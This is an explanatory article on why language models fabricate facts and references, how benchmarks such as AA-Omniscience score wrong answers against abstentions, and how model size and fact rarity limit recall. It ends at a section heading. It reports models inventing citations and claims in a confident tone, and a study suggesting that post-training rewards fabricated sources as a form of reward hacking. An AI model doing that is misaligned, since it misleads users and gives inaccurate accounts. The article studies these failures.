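# Factual recall and fabricated claims in hosted and locally run language models

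## How a language model answers a question of fact

In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. Two librarians searched databases, catalogues and printed indexes but could not find the article, because it did not exist. In the library's account, *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), the librarian Rebecca Schneider traced the citation to a 300-word web post whose bibliography was mostly invented by OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

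Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. They answer many questions of fact from memory, without looking anything up, and are often right. When memory fails, they often produce something plausible instead, such as a date in the right format or a made-up article attributed to a real scholar and a real journal. Libraries now receive requests for such articles, and Vergano reported in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia attributes 15 percent of its emailed reference questions to ChatGPT.

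### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and returns a probability for every word that could come next. In their example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens are close to whole words.

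A language model handles a question like any other context. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, so a good answer is a probable continuation. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the context, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

The date 1636 appears next to Harvard's name in a huge amount of text. If each year is a single token, a model asked "In what year was Harvard founded?" might therefore give 1636 a probability of 0.97 and give 0.01 to 1638, the date on John Harvard's statue in Harvard Yard. The program would then draw 1636 nearly every time, print it and stop.

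When a user asks the same question about a small-town historical society that only two or three web pages mention, the model has almost nothing linking the name to a year, but it has a strong pattern that a four-digit year belongs in that position, most likely between 1870 and 1980. The probability is spread over about a hundred years, with perhaps 0.02 on the most likely one. The program draws one, say 1924, and prints it, following exactly the same steps as it did for Harvard. Neither answer involves looking up a record of founding dates, so the program doesn't switch to making up a date when a record is missing. The reader gets a four-digit year in both cases and doesn't see the probabilities that would distinguish them (0.97 against 0.02). Taking the most probable token every time, instead of drawing at random, would not help, because some year is always the most probable.

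A model can also answer "I don't know," but the way developers train and grade models tends to keep the probability of that answer low.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, but each reply on its own looks like a correct one.

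The same goes for longer answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and three made-up claims about the study's design in the same tone. A single session illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the whole distribution of human language, not to word-by-word prediction. They note that people also produce one word at a time, and their statistical argument does not depend on next-word prediction. The loop described above explains why an invented year looks like a remembered one, but the reason models invent facts so often lies in training.

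### Parameters and training

A language model stores what it retains of its training text in its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and it ranges from under a billion to many trillions, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per parameter, so the parameters cannot hold all of the text word for word.

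Training starts with pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to a guessing game. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Over billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, a good deal of arithmetic and many facts, because knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the words after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". But it is trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

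Adding reliable text to the training data does not remove the problem. Galactica, a 2022 model, was trained on about 48 million scientific papers, reference works and related examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that it still produced authoritative-sounding false claims and fabricated references, and that its public demonstration was short-lived. Its training had made it fluent in scientific language but did not ensure that each sentence it wrote was true.

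The product of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but has had no special training in following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide this work into three stages:

- Instruction tuning trains the model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses.
- Preference alignment trains it on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model has chosen over the other.
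- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics.

Post-training changes what a model does when it lacks a fact, sometimes for the worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to base and post-trained versions of several models. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but concedes that models simply obeying a request for sources could produce the same numbers.

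### Recall and retrieval

Recall means producing a fact from the parameters alone, while retrieval means putting search results or documents in the model's context for it to answer from. The model generates its answer with the same loop in both cases. If the historical society's own web page is in the context and gives the founding year as 1931, then 1931 becomes by far the most probable continuation, however rare the fact was in training.

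Retrieval helps a great deal, but the answer then depends on what the search returns. In February 2026 a user asked ScottAI, a reference agent that searches a university library's own pages, whether the library offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI said yes, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. It had found a 2019 news item and treated it as current, according to *Beyond the Chatbot* (Carnegie Mellon University Libraries, 2026). Even a correct and current document is not always enough. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can misread a retrieved fact, or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what they learned in training.

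Studies of recall therefore have to switch search off. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They caution that systems with retrieval may perform differently.

### Hosted and locally run models

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. A locally run model runs on the user's own hardware, which is possible only if the developer has published the model's parameters, also called weights. Models with published weights are called open-weight models. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is proprietary and available only as a hosted service.

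Open-weight models don't always run locally. The term means that the developer has published the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can host them for others. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, and Kalai and colleagues got their three birthdays from it through DeepSeek's own app. Topaz and colleagues also used a hosted interface to reach the open-weight models in their study. Results from testing an open-weight model on a server apply to a copy on someone's laptop only to the extent that the two are the same model, and people often compress a model to make it fit on a laptop.

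### Naming the ways an answer can fail

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that does not exist, such as a paper, an archive record or a court case. A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. An abstention is an answer in which the model declines to guess or says it does not know. Here are four possible answers to the question about Harvard. Edward Whitcombe and his book do not exist.

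| Answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| "1636." | Correct |
| "1638." | A hallucination. It names nothing that does not exist, so it is not a fabrication. |
| "1638, according to Edward Whitcombe's *Charters of the Bay Colony* (1911)." | A hallucination about the date, together with a fabrication (the book) |
| "I don't know." | An abstention |

The distinction between a wrong fact and an invented thing is common. *HAD* (2025), a classification made for software that detects hallucinations, similarly separates a "factual recall error" from a "fabricated entity".

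Corrupted references are harder to classify. Schneider, the Virginia librarian, asked ChatGPT for an article with sources about the singer Ella Fitzgerald, and it gave four sources. Two were entirely fictional, which makes them fabrications. One had a real author and title but the wrong publisher, so it was clearly a corrupted reference. The last attached the title of a children's book to the wrong author, and it is hard to say how many details can be wrong before a reference no longer points to a real work. Under Naboulsi's rule, a mistake is an ordinary error if the details still identify the intended work, and a fabrication if they identify a different real work.

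Topaz and colleagues used a more mechanical test. They called a reference fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes, and verifiable if the title was real and at least one identifier led to that paper. If the title was real but no identifier led to that paper, they called it a partial match. For example, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Only 51.7% of the verifiable references they could check for authorship listed the right authors. Typically, the model kept the true first author and invented the rest. The fabrication rate therefore leaves out corrupted references, which appear among both the partial matches and the verifiable references.

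Any such test also has to treat "not found" as "does not exist". Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the public broadcaster WKAR that she cannot prove an article does not exist, only report that it is missing from the places where she would expect it (WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026)).

Some language models often decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, against 1% for the older o4-mini. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests for a reference, while most of the other models never declined. *Important notice*, from the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross, tells researchers that generative AI tools "always produce an answer",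 which is a fair description of many models but too strong as a general claim.

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In research on summaries it came to mean anything the source document does not support, even if it is true. It later took on its present everyday sense of a false claim about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the term's use for language models with its medical meaning, a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A model's false claim involves no such experience. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace.

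### Two hard cases

Suppose a model that has not learned the historical society's founding date correctly guesses 1924. The answer is true, so it is not a hallucination. It would be one under a common rival definition, mentioned by Kalai and colleagues, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition has little effect on grading, because someone checking answers against a key cannot tell a lucky guess from recall. Every accuracy score therefore includes some luck. OpenAI puts the chance of guessing a birthday at 1 in 365, so a model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would get about ten right. On yes-or-no questions, it would get about half right. Asking the same question several times helps distinguish recall from guessing, since a remembered date tends to recur, while the model gave a different birthday for Kalai each time. But a model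 can also repeat the same wrong date.

The other hard case is a true claim with a fabricated source. In *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), a High Court case in London, a homeless man's barrister argued that the local council had failed to consider the man's medical conditions, and cited an earlier case, *Ibrahim*, that did not exist. The judge found the argument "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", and could not determine whether the barrister had used AI. In an American case, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow asked ChatGPT for cases supporting a position he thought well established, and put the results into a draft brief without checking them, as the ABA Journal reported in *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*.

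Liu and colleagues propose breaking such answers into separate claims and classifying the whole answer as a hallucination if any claim is false. The answer "1636, according to Edward Whitcombe's *Charters of the Bay Colony*" makes a true claim about Harvard and a false one about a book. A test that grades only the year will mark this answer correct and miss the fabrication.

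## Measuring recall, wrong answers and abstention

The simplest way to test recall is to ask a model questions with search switched off and count the correct answers. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" then both score zero, although only the wrong answer can mislead someone. AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, counts the two separately.

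Artificial Analysis tests models without tools partly because search depends on recall. The company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

### The questions

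*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that had 6,000 questions at launch, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from facts in authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, then revised or deleted the bad ones. People's only role was to review the results.

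One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases do, so the program narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another was when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The program deleted that question because its answer is a fact about a web page rather than about Python. Every remaining question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

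Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so they also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores are therefore little evidence of how models do on easy questions. A model that gets many of the difficult ones wrong may still give Harvard's founding date correctly nearly every time. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may give models from the same family an advantage.

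### The instruction and the four grades

The model receives a topic and a question, with instructions to give just the answer. The instructions also tell it to say if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second model then compares the answer with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this at launch, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models that the researchers tried. According to the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Luna took over in August 2026. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

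| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct (accurate, but not detailed enough) |
| "28.0" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

A hedged guess counts as not attempted. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is which philosopher first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This response gets no credit, even though Ginet is the correct answer.

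The line between correct and partially correct is less clear. Under the instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. The model loses no points for either grade, so this inconsistency affects accuracy more than it affects the count of wrong answers.

### Three measures from four grades

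Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts the rest as zero. It runs from −100 to 100.

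Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Per 100 questions, the net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, so Fable gives 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers. It fails to give a fully correct answer to 21 questions in 100, and 12 of those 21 answers are wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. The other 9 are abstentions or partially correct answers. (The leaderboard rounds its figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

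Fable gives a wrong answer to 12 in 100 questions. If we leave out abstentions and partial answers, the share is 12 in 91, or 13%. The 57% figure is higher because it covers only the questions Fable doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gives a wrong answer.

The same mistake can make even a model with a low rate look worse than it is. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The rate's denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to less than 4.2% of all questions.

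Other tests use "hallucination rate" to mean something different. Vectara, a company that sells search software, publishes a leaderboard based on models' summaries of documents. Its hallucination rate is the share of summaries containing something that the document does not support. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports the figure in its title from the leaderboard's October 2025 edition. Vectara's test gives the model the facts and requires it to recall very little, so the 0.7% is almost no help in predicting what the model would score on AA-Omniscience.

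### A low rate can come from silence

A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. On the current leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B with 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, and models of that size recall few expert facts. Its low rate means that when it lacks the right answer, it nearly always declines or gives a partial answer.

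A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than correct ones. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. For every 100 questions, it therefore gave 16 correct answers and about 22 wrong ones, which is 26% of the remaining 84. Its net score was about −6, lower than the 0 it would have scored by answering none.

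Gemini 4 Argon differs in that it also answers a large share of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy, a 15% hallucination rate and a net score of 42 on the original question set, which means about 8 wrong answers in 100. On the current set, its hallucination rate is 4%, so it gives at most about 4 wrong answers in 100, whatever its accuracy, compared with 12 for Fable.

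### A year of results

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a net score of 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, although its hallucination rate was 88%. It led because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

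The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy and the net score, so they can be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53% | 88% | 13 | 40 | 43 |
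| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 15% | 42 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 51% | 43 | 20 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12 | 13 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gives far fewer wrong answers because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. When it does not know an answer, it still guesses more often than not. Google's Argon improved by abstaining much more readily than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although its accuracy was 5 points lower. Both changes reduce the number of false answers a user sees, but an abstention leaves the user to find the answer elsewhere.

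More reasoning before answering seems to raise the score only a little. Fable scored 67 at its highest reasoning setting, and 65 and 64 at the next two.

The last row of the table comes from a different set of questions, version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed questions that nearly all strong models answer correctly and the 600 that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions directly. But most models score lower on version 1.1, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 79% probably understates the improvement.

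Version 1.1 has its own public sample, which anyone can use to test a locally run model. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991, so such a sample is good enough for an overall score. For the original public set, Jackson and colleagues advised against relying on results for a single subject, because each subject had too few questions left.

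Model rankings varied by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Someone choosing a model for medical questions would learn more from the health scores than from the overall ranking.

### What a wrong answer should cost

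The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. A model that always abstained would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. The leading models now score far above zero, so always abstaining would no longer rank near the top, but it would still beat any model with a negative score.

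Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer. A model that attempted every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that answered nothing would still score 0. I don't think any single penalty can be right for every use, as Argon and Astra illustrate.

On the original questions, Argon and Astra had almost equal net scores, 42 and 43. With a penalty of half a point for each wrong answer, Astra would lead by 53 to 46. Argon would lead if the penalty were more than about 1.1 points. A penalty of ten points might suit a lawyer, who could put a false case before a court. Argon would then score −30 and Astra −137, both lower than the zero that a model would score by always abstaining. Fable's score on the current questions would stay above zero until the penalty reached about 6.6 points. These calculations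 assume that each model's behaviour stays the same, but a model told of a higher penalty might abstain more often.

The instruction can also encourage more caution than the scoring rule rewards. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half. The instruction gives no threshold and only ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. A model that followed it strictly would answer only when almost certain, and would miss points as a result. The scores therefore depend partly on how cautiously a model interprets the instruction.

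Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, uses two components of AA-Omniscience instead of the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%. Oddly, a model that always abstained would get the full 5%.

### Other tests of recall

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini often gave no answer, uses questions written by people. It reports the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of that share and accuracy. By the same formulas, with partial answers not counted as attempts, Argon gets 86% of its attempts right on AA-Omniscience and Astra gets 76%. Astra still has the higher F-score, 69 against 63, because the F-score gives more weight to answering many questions. The choice of measure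 can therefore change which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the grades.

HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the test Humanity's Last Exam, divides its questions evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis runs it without giving the model tools, and the model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The stated confidence makes it possible to check calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. But the headline score ignores confidence and counts only correct answers, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong guess.

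### From short answers to long ones

People often ask for an explanation or a report, which may contain dozens of claims. Even if only 2% of claims were wrong, a text with 50 claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

Results on short questions may not predict that 2% well. A test question can ask for a fact the model lacks, whereas in an essay the model can leave out a date it doesn't know, which should lower the error rate. But when it writes an essay, nobody asks it about each claim separately or reminds it that abstaining is better than being wrong. AA-Omniscience also asks for only the answer, which gives a model no reason to add an invented book or article in support, so a good score is weak evidence that the model's references are real.

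Tests of long answers differ in how they count errors. FActScore, one of the earlier tests that Jackson and colleagues cite, breaks a long text into single claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. That share can be high even when the text contains a disastrous mistake. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, is much stricter. Artificial Analysis checks each piece of legal work against the documents supplied with the task and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Because Harvey LAB-AA tests faithfulness to documents, it cannot show how often a model would make errors in a long answer from memory.

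## How model size and the rarity of a fact limit recall

A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out the founding year of a small-town historical society, because no rule connects the society's name to the year. Unless training stored the year in the model's parameters, the model has to guess.

Recall depends partly on how much a model can store. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking the right year out of about a hundred takes a little under seven bits. A model has a fixed number of parameters, so it can store only a limited number of such facts.

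### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a language model can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They used controlled datasets of three-part facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so they knew exactly how much there was to learn.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test of how much a model can store, using invented biographies. A program draws each person's attributes at random, so the model can't infer one from the others, and writes them into sentences with a template. Without the name, each person's attributes amount to about 47.6 bits. After training, the researchers count the bits the model has stored and divide by its number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, one person takes up about 24 parameters, and a model with a billion parameters would have room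 for about 42 million people if it stored nothing else.

According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the figure of 2 bits per parameter holds when a model sees each fact 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. A rare fact is therefore harder to recall both because it has to compete with common ones for space and because the model stores it less efficiently.

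In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained very small models, with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers measured this memorization by how much the model would help to compress the strings, and kept adding strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

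The two estimates count different things (facts in one case, random tokens in the other), and both come from artificial text, but they are close enough to give a sense of scale. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorize particular passages until they reach capacity, then increasingly learn general patterns instead.

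### Fourteen hundred obscure questions

Bit counts set an upper limit on what a model can store, but they don't predict how many questions it will answer. Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) measured how many questions models answer in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The project grew out of a question Li had asked new models for years, about a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

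The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a university, museum, bridge or sports club. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question is in the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of them answered correctly.

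Li then tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy, averaged over the tiers, rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. The gain differs a lot between tiers:

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
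| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

Even fairly small models answer most first-tier questions, and hardly any open-weight model answers those in the top tiers, so a larger model gains little at either end. In the middle tiers, accuracy climbs from near zero to near 100% as models get larger. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve that rises at a different model size, and the average of the seven curves is close to a straight line.

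Some of the strength of the relation between size and accuracy comes from the study's design. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, and also left out models that refused too often or that post-training had damaged. But the relation also appears on SimpleQA, whose questions were not sorted by model size. Across ten open-weight models with published SimpleQA scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

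#### Total and active parameters

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those it uses for a given token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token needs.

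Total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's recall better than active parameters do. Among the 41 such models in Li's set, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore recall much more than an ordinary ("dense") model that does the same amount of computation per token, provided the machine has enough memory for all the experts.

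The difference may be smaller than those percentages suggest. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) audited the first version of Li's paper and pointed out that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range so narrow that any relation would look weak. When they compared how well each count predicted the size of a model left out of the fit, the active count did only about 13% worse.

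#### No measurable gain over time

Small models have become much better at reasoning. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month among models of equal size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, however, recall accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If recall had followed the densing law, which says that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, it would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

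The confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points a month, so the data are consistent with an improvement of up to about 4 points a year, but not with anything like the progress in reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC seriously criticized other parts of the paper, but this result held in every check they tried, including separate adjustments for each developer and model family.

Better training can fit a method of reasoning into fewer parameters because the method is a general procedure, but a founding year doesn't compress in that way. Someone who replaces a 2024 model on a laptop with a 2026 model of the same size should expect better reasoning but, on this evidence, recall of about the same number of obscure facts.

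### What counts as a rare fact

A famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them include the year it opened. For well-known institutions and places (those with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia), the models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, they gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time.

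Recall also depends on the kind of source in which a fact appears. Founding years of towns were the hardest to recall relative to the towns' fame, perhaps because the year tends to appear once, in the "History" section of an article, while most mentions of the town concern its weather, sports or transport. Founding years of journals were unusually easy, which Li attributes to the journal names and publication dates in bibliographies, a source that does not help with the local historical society's founding year.

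Citations explained only about a third of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Tri Dao, whose attention software is widely used, had about 3,000 citations and every model recognised him, while the database researcher Dan Suciu had 24,000 and only 18% did. Models recognised people with common names less often, even after Li took citations into account. Recall seems to depend on how many documents state the particular fact next to the person's name. Li couldn't count those documents without the training data, so this remains an interpretation of indirect measures.

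### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which produced 8,913 references to check. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

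A program called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic records. Details that matched a real work raised the reference's score, and details that contradicted it lowered the score. The researchers multiplied this score by one for relevance to the topic to get a quality between 0 and 1. A quality of 0.5 could therefore come from real works with several wrong details, so it doesn't necessarily mean that half the references were real.

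They fitted the formula to 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when *z* is zero.

For an 8-billion-parameter model on climate change, *z* = 1.337 + 2.796 − 5.190 = −1.057, which gives a quality of 0.26. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

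| Model size | Climate change (*S* = 1,200,000) | Rural school dropout prevention (*S* = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The large model does better on both topics, but its result on the rare one, rural school dropout, is only slightly above the small model's result on the common one, climate change. Going from the rare topic to the common one improves the result about as much as multiplying the model's size by 26. To reach a quality of 0.5, a model would need about 41 billion parameters for climate change and about 1.1 trillion for rural school dropout.

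DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't among the 16 models, so it can serve as a check on the formula, though only a rough one because it is a mixture-of-experts model. For its 1.6 trillion total parameters, the formula predicts scores of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout. The model scored 0.90 and 0.43. Each topic has only ten references, so the second gap could be chance, but Smith and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models generally fall below the curve for dense ones.

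They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are so far outside the range of the data that they show only that increasing model size is an inefficient way to improve recall about rural school dropout.

#### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with superposition. Inside a model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others, and this interference can obscure the concept it is retrieving.

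More parameters provide more dimensions, which reduces the overlap between directions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in a space with 100 dimensions and by about 0.01 in one with 10,000. Frequent repetition of a fact in training strengthens its signal. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference, so a larger model can recall facts with weaker signals.

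If that is right, small models should mainly recall the best-known papers on a topic, and larger models should also recall more obscure ones. The references support this. Among those that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The explanation fits the data, but others could too. It relies on three assumptions about how signal, dimensions and frequency grow, and the study can't test them separately.

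#### From templates to real papers

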